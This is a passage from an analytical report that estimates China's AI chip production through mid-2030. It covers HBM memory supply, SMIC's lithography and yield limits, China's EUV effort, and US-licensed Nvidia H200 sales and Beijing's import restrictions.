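Epoch AI also describes an optimistic case in which Huawei alone makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at least twelve times the 2028 estimate. It assumes that Chinese factories can process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, and that they use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, about 18 times the capacity at the end of 2026.

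More wafers explain only part of the increase after 2028. Epoch AI assumes that the only AI chip model Huawei makes in 2030 will be the Ascend 980, with 384 GB of memory and eight times the computing power of a 950. Each 980 would equal about 4 H100e, so each gigabyte of memory would support three times as much computing power as in an Ascend 960. The remaining four- to sixfold increase comes from the supply of memory. Huawei has published no specifications for the 980, and Epoch AI calls the memory figure especially uncertain. If the 980 had the same ratio of memory to computing power as the 960, it would carry about 1,150 GB, and Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 4 to 6 million H100e.

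The wafer assumption is also generous. Epoch AI cites estimates that China's total DRAM capacity could reach 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. If 30% of that went to HBM and everything else stayed the same, Huawei's output would be 8 to 13 million H100e. The memory makers would also have to give up a lot of profitable business. Wang and colleagues calculate that conventional DRAM yields more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, and at higher margins. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026 with almost no HBM sales. Its listing prospectus does not mention HBM, although the company could still move capacity to it, especially under government pressure.

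Logic dies could become the bottleneck before Huawei reached 18 million H100e. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so most of the 980's extra computing power would have to come from more silicon. Scaling up from the Ascend 950 suggests that making 12 to 18 million H100e would take 62,000 to 93,000 SMIC wafers a month if 30% of the silicon ended up in working chips, or half as many at 60%. SMIC is expected to have capacity for 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, some of which must go to makers of phone chips and Huawei's rivals in AI. Huawei is building its own factories, which could ease any shortage, and better designs could reduce the silicon needed.

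Even if all these conditions hold, much of the new capacity will arrive too late for a training run that has to finish in 2030. With a five-month production time, a chip ready at the end of June 2030 needs memory from a wafer started by the end of January. Factories that open after that cannot supply memory for chips needed by June.

### How fast could Chinese memory production grow?

CXMT has already expanded faster than forecasters expected. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues projected that it would reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030. By June 2026, Wang and colleagues expected 500,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT may also be moving capacity to HBM sooner than Wang and colleagues' model assumes. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) reports that CXMT is shifting about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. That is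 twice the model's figure for the end of 2026, but it is hard to reconcile with the limited production that Reuters described months later.

Raising yield is a faster way to increase output than building new factories. Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield for HBM3E at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% for SK Hynix, the market leader. Reaching 50% would roughly double CXMT's output from the same wafers. Other firms are also entering the HBM business. YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, plans to use half the capacity of a new plant for DRAM and to move into HBM assembly, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. YMTC already bonds wafers to make its flash memory, and that experience is useful for stacking DRAM.

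*Escape Velocity* (2026), by the consultancy Futurum, goes further, putting CXMT only one generation behind the leaders and forecasting that China will master HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, by 2028. But one of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. Making a product cheaply in volume is also much harder than making it at all. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei has an HBM design with twice the data pin density of Samsung's and SK Hynix's mass-produced chips. More pins could increase the bandwidth of each stack, but Huawei still needs a factory that can produce the design.

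CXMT has also missed targets. Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that the company had delayed HBM3 to the second half of 2026. Wang and colleagues found that CXMT was still struggling to produce stacks of eight dies reliably and had more trouble with stacks of twelve. Thin dies crack and warp, and each added layer can ruin the whole stack. The 960DT's larger memory will probably require taller stacks than the 96 GB version of the 950DT, so CXMT may have to make a harder product while it is still trying to raise its yields.

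Tighter equipment controls could make these problems worse. In 2025 CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and Patel and colleagues argued that well-designed sanctions could slow the conversion "massively". HBM needs vertical copper connections through each die, and the machines that etch and fill the holes are an obvious target for new controls. US rules already restrict sales by the US supplier Lam Research, but Epoch AI lists etching tools from Japan's Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled. A new US rule would therefore have little effect unless Japan adopted it too. Allies have often matched US controls six months late or not at all, and Chinese firms have used the delay to stockpile machines.

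CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, when it expected to be added to the Entity List. New controls might therefore have little effect in 2027 but much more in 2029 and 2030, when the company would need tools for several times its present capacity. Controls on bonding equipment look less promising, because older machines can do the same work more slowly at little extra cost.

### Cumulative output by mid-2030

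These estimates support three paths for the output of all Chinese AI chip designers, none of which is a published forecast. The paths start from the 0.9 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted up to the start of 2026, and include chips that use non-HBM or smuggled memory.

| Period | Low (million H100e) | Middle (million H100e) | High (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
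| 2026 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2027 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 2028 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 2029 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| January–June 2030 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| **Total, rounded** | **6** | **12** | **25** |

In the middle path, CXMT increases production as Wang and colleagues expect through 2028. Chinese HBM is then enough for 1.5 million H100e in 2028, and other memory is enough for another half a million. By the end of 2030, China makes 300,000 HBM wafers a month, half the number in Epoch AI's optimistic case. Computing power per gigabyte doubles from its 2028 level instead of tripling. Those two differences reduce Huawei's 2030 output from 12–18 million H100e to 4–6 million. If Huawei still has about 65% of the market, the national total for 2030 is about 8 million H100e. China makes 41% of that total by the end of June if output is doubling every year.

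The high path doubles the output from Chinese HBM in 2027 and 2028, through better yields or an earlier shift of wafers to HBM. For 2030, it uses the midpoint of Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei, 15 million H100e, plus 8 million from other designers. SMIC would need enough logic capacity for all of them, which makes this path considerably less likely than the middle one.

In the low path, HBM capacity stalls at about half the level expected for 2028 because yield problems persist or equipment controls work. Output falls in 2027 when the foreign stockpile runs out. It doubles between 2028 and 2030 only because newer chips do more computation with each gigabyte. This path best matches the tightened scenario, although CXMT could end up on it without new controls.

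The middle and high totals depend heavily on timing. Nearly 60% of the computing power in the middle path, and more than 70% in the high path, arrives after the end of 2028. A six-month delay in the middle path would reduce its total by mid-2030 from 12 million H100e to about 9 million.

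## Could better chipmaking technology raise China's output after 2028?

Memory limits Chinese AI chip production now, but the larger forecasts for 2030 also depend on SMIC making far more logic dies. On the middle path, SMIC would have to make enough for about 8 million H100e in 2030, seven times the output of 2026. On the high path, it would have to make enough for about 23 million. SMIC could achieve part of this increase by improving its DUV process and adding machines. Beijing is also funding a Chinese EUV machine, and Huawei plans to stack logic dies.

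### Fine circuits from older machines

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. SMIC's best machines use 193 nm light and focus it more sharply through a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion. One exposure still cannot print parallel lines that repeat much more closely than every 76 nm. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip built on N+3, SMIC's newest process, and found wires that repeat every 32.5 nm (*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*).

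SMIC closes the gap with multipatterning, which builds up one layer of the circuit in several rounds. For the tightest layers, the machine first prints widely spaced lines. Engineers coat the sides of each line with a thin film and etch away the line itself, which leaves two narrower lines. One round would reduce the line spacing from 76 nm to 38 nm, which is slightly too wide for N+3. A second round turns the two lines into four and could in principle bring the spacing down to 19 nm. Further exposures then cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap. The patent analyst chentfred counts up to five masks for one such layer in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*.

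An unsigned website, *The Fab visualizations*, cites industry estimates that 7 nm circuitry takes 30 to 34 exposures with DUV, compared with about nine with EUV. If that is roughly right, each finished wafer needs three to four times as many passes through a lithography machine with DUV, which takes more machine time. Each pass also has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres and adds another chance of a defect.

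N+3, which SMIC makes without EUV, packs transistors slightly more densely than TSMC's N6, which TSMC makes with EUV. But SMIC achieved this density partly through design changes that it can't repeat. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* lists several, including electrical contacts placed directly over the gates and smaller transistors with fewer fins. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* still found the process "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

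Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to reach 137 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 113 million for N+3. TSMC's N3P already reaches about 224 million, and TSMC plans to start production on a denser process by 2028, so SMIC's density would still be about half of TSMC's.

### Why defects hurt large dies most

If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies that escape them shrinks exponentially with area:

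yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, whose die measures 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those dies work, the wafer averages one fatal defect per 384 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 12% of 800-square-millimetre ones.

A standard wafer fits about 143 whole dies of 400 square millimetres. About 50 would work, enough for 25 two-die chips like the Ascend 950. The same wafer fits about 65 dies of 800 square millimetres, of which eight would work, enough for eight single-die chips. Each chip has the same area of logic in both designs, but Huawei gets about three times as many chips with the smaller dies.

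The 70% figure is an assumption. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reported yields of below 50% for SMIC's 7 nm process and 90% for TSMC's, but these figures mean little without the die size.

N+4 would also help yield, because the same circuit would fit on a smaller die. Shrinking the Ascend 950's die by a sixth would give about 45% more working dies per wafer if the defect rate stayed the same. The defect rate will probably be higher at first, since N+4 will need even more complicated patterning.

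Huawei plans to give the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times the computing power of the 950. Even with 20% more transistors in the same area, the 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon as the 950. Huawei can keep yields reasonable by putting several small dies in each package, an approach that TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers for Chinese chips in general. This makes each chip more powerful, but it doesn't reduce the number of wafers needed for a given amount of computing power.

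### How many wafers could China process?

Index.vn reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that China will be able to process 50,000 wafers a month in 2030 at 12 nm and below, with a yield of about 50%. If memory were plentiful and every wafer went to dies like the Ascend 950's, a year's output would be

50,000 × 12 × 143 × 0.5 ÷ 2 ≈ 21 million chips,

or 10.7 million H100e. At the 35% yield in the example above, it would be 7.6 million.

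Chinese officials are aiming much higher, according to Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*. Its sources described a goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month by 2027 or early 2028, and one mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. The table converts each figure in the same way.

| Forecast or target | Wafers a month | Potential H100e a year at 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
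| Morgan Stanley, 2027 | 20,000 | 4.3 million |
| Morgan Stanley, 2030 | 50,000 | 10.7 million |
| Patel and colleagues, 2027 | 80,000 | 17 million |
| Chinese target, 2027–28 | 100,000 | 21 million |
| Chinese target, 2030 | 600,000 | 129 million |

The 2030 target is not credible as a forecast. Meeting it would give China more AI computing power in a year than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, and Nikkei Asia itself doubts that Chinese firms can get the equipment.

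Estimates of even present capacity differ widely. Nikkei Asia's sources put it below 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026, while Patel and colleagues expected 45,000 by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes a UBS estimate that China is aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027, but UBS appears to include older processes, counting everything from 28 nm down. The same article quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, telling investors that some tools the company had bought might not form working production lines in 2026 because it had not yet obtained the supporting equipment. Counting installed machines could therefore overstate what SMIC can make.

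Phone chips also compete for these wafers. Patel and colleagues point out that Huawei could make fewer phone chips, and that TSMC can still make them for Oppo and Xiaomi. If two-thirds of the capacity in Morgan Stanley's 2030 forecast went to AI chips, it would support about 7 million H100e a year on N+3 or 8.6 million on N+4, which is close to what the middle path needs.

### Controls on lithography machines

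SMIC needs more immersion machines to add capacity. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Export controls now block many advanced models, but some Chinese factories can still buy ASML's NXT:1980Di, which is good enough for 7 nm chips. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to end those sales. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that it would also ban servicing, which could hurt production much sooner than ending sales because it would affect machines already running.

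The effect of a sales ban depends on how much capacity SMIC already has. If SMIC could not expand beyond the 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected for 2026, it could still make dies for 13 million H100e a year at 50% yield, far more than the middle path requires. At 20,000 wafers a month, the limit would be 4.3 million a year even if SMIC made no phone chips, while the middle path needs 3.3 million in the first half of 2030 alone.

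Chinese toolmakers could replace some of the lost imports. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that they have gained ground in etching, deposition and polishing, but that lithography is still a critical constraint. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) cites plans for about five Chinese immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, by James's count.

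The Chinese machines are also less capable. The most advanced known design, from the Huawei-linked firm Yuliangsheng, is meant for 28 nm chips. AI Futures Project compares it to ASML's technology of 2007. ASML took another eight years to produce a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC began selling 7 nm chips three years after that. At the same pace, Yuliangsheng, which had a prototype in 2025, would produce a 7 nm machine in 2033, and chips made with it would go on sale in 2036.

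UBS sounds more optimistic and expects China to produce immersion DUV systems in high volume within two to five years. The two forecasts are compatible, because China could build many machines for 28 nm long before it has one that can print 7 nm reliably. SMIC could use even 28 nm machines for the coarser layers of advanced chips, which would free its ASML machines for the finest layers.

### China's EUV program

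With an EUV machine, SMIC could print many of its finest chip layers in one exposure each. A secret government project in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, using some parts salvaged from older ASML equipment. By December 2025 it could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's goal was to make working chips on it by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

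Both dates refer to chips from a prototype, and several problems remain before factory production. Reuters' sources attribute much of the gap with ASML to optics, since Chinese researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those of the German firm Carl Zeiss. The light source also has to be powerful and run for long periods without contaminating the mirrors. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex unveiled a 15 W source in October 2026. ASML's production machines use about 250 W or more, and a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. Langdao Silex expects mass production to take three to five years, and the light source is only one part of the machine.

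China would also need resists that work with EUV light, which AI Futures Project says Chinese firms have barely begun to develop. After that, a chipmaker has to run large numbers of real wafers through early machines and work with the toolmaker to fix problems. ASML did this for years with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, all of which invested in ASML. ASML shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, and TSMC began commercial 5 nm production with EUV 12 to 14 years later, in 2020. AI Futures Project adds that interval to the date of the Shenzhen prototype and estimates that China would reach the same stage between 2037 and 2039. When it counts from the start of each side's EUV effort instead, it gets 2038 to 2044.

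These base rates come from one company, ASML, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approach works, so it can skip dead ends such as ASML's attempt to make EUV light from xenon instead of tin. It also has ASML veterans, generous state funding and AI tools that can already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine. AI Futures Project treats the effect of future AI systems as a large source of uncertainty, although much of the work will still require physical experiments. If these advantages let China move twice as fast as ASML did, commercial production would begin in 2031 or 2032.

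Korean specialists are more skeptical. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), suspects that China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are futile. He has yet to hear of anyone using in mass production a DUV machine that China announced to great excitement a few years ago. UBS also thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade.

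Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, one of the optimists, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. But ASML's EUV machines could have been described as pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel's forecast, like the government's target, could come true even if China makes no AI chips on an EUV production line by 2030.

### Stacking logic instead of shrinking it

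Huawei also plans to stack circuits vertically. He Tingbo, president of its semiconductor unit, announced in May 2026 that the company's high-end chips would match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). The technique, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two layers of silicon and joins them through tiny copper pads. Some signals then travel a short distance between layers instead of crossing the whole die, which saves time and power.

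Huawei is using LogicFolding in phone chips first. It reports that its 2026 Kirin has 54% higher density, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed, although Epoch AI notes that the power and speed gains come from different settings and can't be achieved together. Only the most critical parts of that chip are in two layers. The first Ascend AI chip with LogicFolding, the 990, is due in 2030.

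The headline density counts transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint. A folded chip has two layers of silicon in that footprint, so it uses about as much wafer area per transistor as an ordinary one. It may use more if Huawei bonds whole wafers together, because many good dies will be attached to bad ones. With a 35% yield for each die, only 12% of the stacks would have two good layers, and Huawei would get about a third as much working logic from each wafer as it would without stacking. Bonding individually tested dies would avoid most of that loss. Heat is also a bigger problem for an Ascend, which draws hundreds of watts, than for a phone chip, which draws perhaps ten.

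Export controls have done little to prevent this work so far. Epoch AI lists the bonding machines of EV Group and Besi as uncontrolled, and Chinese customers' share of Besi's sales rose from just over a quarter in early 2025 to 45% by the end of that year. EV Group is Austrian and Besi is Dutch, so the US would probably need European help to cut off the supply. Existing controls do cover some tools for making the vertical connections through silicon that Huawei would need for stacks of three or more layers.

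### What could be in service by mid-2030

Chips in service at the end of June 2030 will come from wafers that SMIC started months earlier, on machines it had installed and tuned by 2029. Chinese EUV machines therefore add nothing to the total, even if the prototype makes its first chips on the government's schedule. LogicFolding adds almost nothing. If Ascend chips that use it made up a tenth of the middle path's output in the first half of 2030, they would account for 0.3 million of the path's total of 12 million H100e, and Huawei could have used the same silicon for ordinary chips.

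Better DUV yields and more DUV machines could eventually raise China's output, but mainly in the high path. In the middle path, memory probably runs short before logic, so extra logic dies would help only if designers used them to pair more computing power with each gigabyte of memory.

A shortage of logic dies could keep output below the high path. If capacity follows Morgan Stanley's forecast, two-thirds of the wafers go to AI chips, half the dies work, and production moves to N+4 in 2029, Chinese factories could make dies for about 7.9 million H100e in 2029 and 4.3 million in the first half of 2030. The high path has 9.0 million and 8.8 million in those periods. Unless designers had stockpiled dies earlier, the total by mid-2030 would fall from 25 million H100e to about 19 million. With 80,000 wafers a month instead, the total would be about 23 million.

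The newer technologies could have a larger effect after 2030. Chinese DUV machines could let SMIC keep expanding without imports in the first half of the 2030s, and LogicFolding could make each Ascend considerably more powerful if Huawei solves the yield and heat problems. On ASML's timetable, chips made with Chinese EUV machines would not arrive in volume until the late 2030s.

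## How much would chip sales permitted by Washington add?

Large purchases from Nvidia would add computing power faster than Chinese chipmakers could, because TSMC already makes Nvidia's chips in volume. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that Washington licenses for China. It has the same logic die as the H100 and more memory, so it counts as one H100e. Three million H200s would equal a quarter of all the Chinese-made chips in the middle path by mid-2030. Nvidia appears to have sold only about 100,000 H200s to China in the six months to late October 2026, and it has since stopped shipping them.

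### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 export-control thresholds, but the Trump administration imposed new controls on it in April 2025. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments, according to a summary by Alpha Spread. The administration reversed itself that summer, and Fortune (2025) reported in August that it planned to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical" issues did not prevent it. It sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's next earnings call.

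Chinese regulators caused part of the shortfall. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), reports that by October 2025 they had banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip with reduced performance. IFP is a Washington think tank that opposes large chip sales to China.

The debate in Washington had meanwhile moved on to the B30A, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. President Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow a Blackwell with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. The B30A would reportedly have had half the logic dies and HBM stacks of the flagship B300 and cost about half as much. A developer could make up for the slower chip by buying twice as many. IFP estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. Trump decided against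 the sale in November.

A month later, on 8 December 2025, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and that AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government, according to JD Supra. The H200, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, is a generation older than the B30A but has more than six times the processing power of the H20. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that an H200 cluster for 8-bit training would cost about 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same computing power. The extra cost is significant, but the Chinese government could partly cover it with subsidies.

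### The terms of the H200 licenses

The formal rule followed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, lists the technical limits: total processing performance below 21,000, memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, and commercial availability in the United States on 13 January 2026. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800.

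Because of the availability date, Nvidia cannot use this rule to sell a later chip to China, even one slowed down to meet the limits. If the rule stays as it is, the best chip that Chinese firms can buy under it in 2030 will be one that Nvidia released in 2024.

The seller must also show that the Chinese buyer has adopted compliance procedures, including screening its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, so H200s go from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a 25% duty on them, and then to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the Bureau still presumes that it will deny licenses for re-exports from other countries and for transfers within China. A Chinese buyer with chips it cannot use would therefore struggle to get permission to pass them to another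 Chinese firm.

Washington also capped the volume of sales to China relative to sales to American customers, according to Virginia Business' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China with some conditions* (2026). *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data center hardware installer Introl, puts the cap at 50%. In *BIS Reverses Course*, Introl calculates that this would allow up to 900,000 H200-equivalents, which it describes as twice China's domestic production capacity for 2026. Epoch AI later estimated 880,000 H100e for Huawei alone, so the cap is closer to one year of Huawei's output.

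A figure in H200-equivalents suggests that the cap compares sales of the same product. If so, the number of H200s Nvidia may sell to China will depend on how many American customers buy. Those customers are moving to newer chips, so the cap will leave little room for growth.

### Why licenses did not lead to deliveries

Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few shipments followed. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of data center revenue in the quarter to July. That revenue was $89 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $0.9 billion.

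Beijing had signaled from the start that it would allow purchases only in "special circumstances", as investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026) reported in January. The Information, as cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), reported that Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited quantities for training. It also reported that total approvals could be fewer than 200,000 chips and that officials wanted firms to prioritize Chinese processors for running finished models.

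ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries of Nvidia H200 chips in August. Each company's American license covered up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that those chips were meant for Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them.

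Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At up to 700 watts each, those chips would draw as much as 420 MW, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Several large internet companies had each brought about 10,000 H200s into the mainland over the previous few months. Small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries.

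Nvidia's reported sales are hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 H200s. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue that Nvidia reported. Sales for that quarter and the previous one total at most $3.3 billion. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, this would pay for 110,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of the chips in Hong Kong, or Reuters' sources may have overstated the number.

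Even small deliveries are useful for training. A firm that used 10,000 H200s for 100 days at 30% utilization could complete a run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, twice Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3. Moving all 600,000 to one site on the mainland would allow a run 60 times as large, about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, if a developer could link them into a single working cluster.

Chinese companies clearly want more H200s. AsiaOne reports that the asking price of a server with eight H200s had reached 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers probably wouldn't pay such prices if they could import H200s freely under the American licenses.

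On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain the decision. Beijing's restrictions could explain it, as could political pressure after Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales as chief executive, resigned. Nvidia also had little financial reason to continue. It expects demand to exceed supply until at least early 2028, and Kress had said in August that the Hopper shipments reduced the company's profit margins. IFP notes that Hopper and Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity, so making a chip for China can mean making one fewer for a customer elsewhere.

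Even with an American license, sales therefore depend on Beijing allowing the imports and on Nvidia choosing to sell the chips in China rather than use the same scarce parts for other customers.

### The graphics cards

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. The cards comply with the ordinary export limits, so their sale does not depend on the H200 policy. Those limits cap each card at about 30% of the H100's performance, so the whole order would add at most about 0.9 million H100e, possibly much less.

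At the maximum performance, Nvidia's cards would cost about $39,000 per H100e of computing power, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Chinese firms may still prefer them because Nvidia's software is better and Huawei cannot fill all its orders.

The cards are unlikely to contribute much to a very large training run, because graphics cards generally lack high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the fast links that let data center chips work as a group. They could help indirectly by running models for users, which would free better chips for training. But Beijing might refuse them, as it refused the RTX Pro 6000D in 2025.

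### What unrestricted sales could have added in 2026

The two most detailed estimates of large exports date from late 2025, before anyone knew how few chips Beijing would admit. IFP compared the computing power that American and Chinese firms would gain from chips made in 2026. Its Blackwell analysis assumed that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 167,000. It also assumed that the United States would get three-quarters of the American chips that China did not buy, and other countries the rest. With no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage would be

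6,890,000 × 0.75 ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31 to 1.

In the conservative export scenario, China buys 26% of the chips that Nvidia had planned to make, which matches its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. Nvidia makes additional chips to replace them, so American buyers get as many as they would have otherwise. The ratio of new American to new Chinese computing power still falls to 4.0 to 1, which implies that China imports about 1.1 million B300-equivalents, or 2.8 to 3.8 million H100e. In the most aggressive scenario, all American chip companies sell comparable products to China, and China gains 1.1 times as much new computing power as the United States.

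The 31-to-1 figure depends heavily on the estimate of Chinese production, which now looks too low. In the middle path, China produces 1.1 million H100e in 2026, or about 320,000 B300-equivalents. With that figure, the ratio without exports falls to about 16 to 1, while the ratio with exports falls only from 4.0 to about 3.6. Exports would still greatly reduce the American advantage, as IFP found, but the advantage without exports is smaller than IFP estimated.

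IFP ran nine export scenarios for the H200 with similar assumptions. It assumed that China would spend as much as in the Blackwell case, apart from smaller subsidies, and would get 70% as much computing power per dollar. Without exports or smuggling, the American advantage would be 21 to 1 in 8-bit arithmetic, or 49 to 1 if American firms made full use of Blackwell's 4-bit mode, which Hopper and Huawei chips lack. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the advantage to between 1.3 and 4.0 to 1 in 8-bit arithmetic, or between 2.1 and 6.7 to 1 with full use of the 4-bit mode. The 8-bit figures are the better guide for training, since IFP found no evidence that leading developers were yet training large models in 4-bit arithmetic in a way that would exploit Blackwell's extra speed.

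McGuire asked how long Chinese chipmakers would need to match a given volume of imported chips. He assumed that Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales would be about 9% of the computing power the company produced that year, a modest share for a country that used to provide 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. His assumptions for Huawei were deliberately generous, at 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even so, the H200s imported in 2026 would provide more computing power than the chips China could make in any year until 2028 or 2029.

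More recent production estimates give the same dates. Annual Chinese output passes 3 million H100e in 2028 on the high path and in 2029 on the middle one. On the low path, it does not reach that level by 2030.

McGuire also divided the imports equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, which would give each company 750,000 H200s in the first year. A company that put all of them in one place would have had a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest in operation at the time. It would be much smaller than Colossus 2 is today, but more than seven times the estimated size of Horinger at the end of 2026.

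Both analyses assumed that China would accept the chips Washington offered. IFP expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia's weaker chips to be short-lived or limited, and noted in December 2025 that Beijing had imposed none on the H200. McGuire interpreted China's refusal of the H20 as a bargaining tactic. That now looks less certain, because Washington then offered much better chips and Beijing admitted only a small number. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell, but a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers would explain its decision at least as well.

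### Do American chips displace Chinese ones?

Supporters of sales argue that every Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center takes an order away from Huawei. They say Huawei would have less revenue to invest, and Chinese developers would keep writing software for Nvidia's platform, so Washington would retain some leverage over them. Huang, who had put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, called giving it up "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

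Opponents reply that Huawei sells everything it can make. IFP argues that imports would therefore add to China's total, and that Beijing would protect demand for domestic chips through purchasing mandates and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure. Conditions in 2026 support the claim that imports would add to the total. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) quotes Benjamin Ho of Maybank, who says DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest chips. As long as HBM limits Huawei's output, losing a customer to Nvidia would shorten Huawei's queue without reducing the number of Ascend chips it makes.

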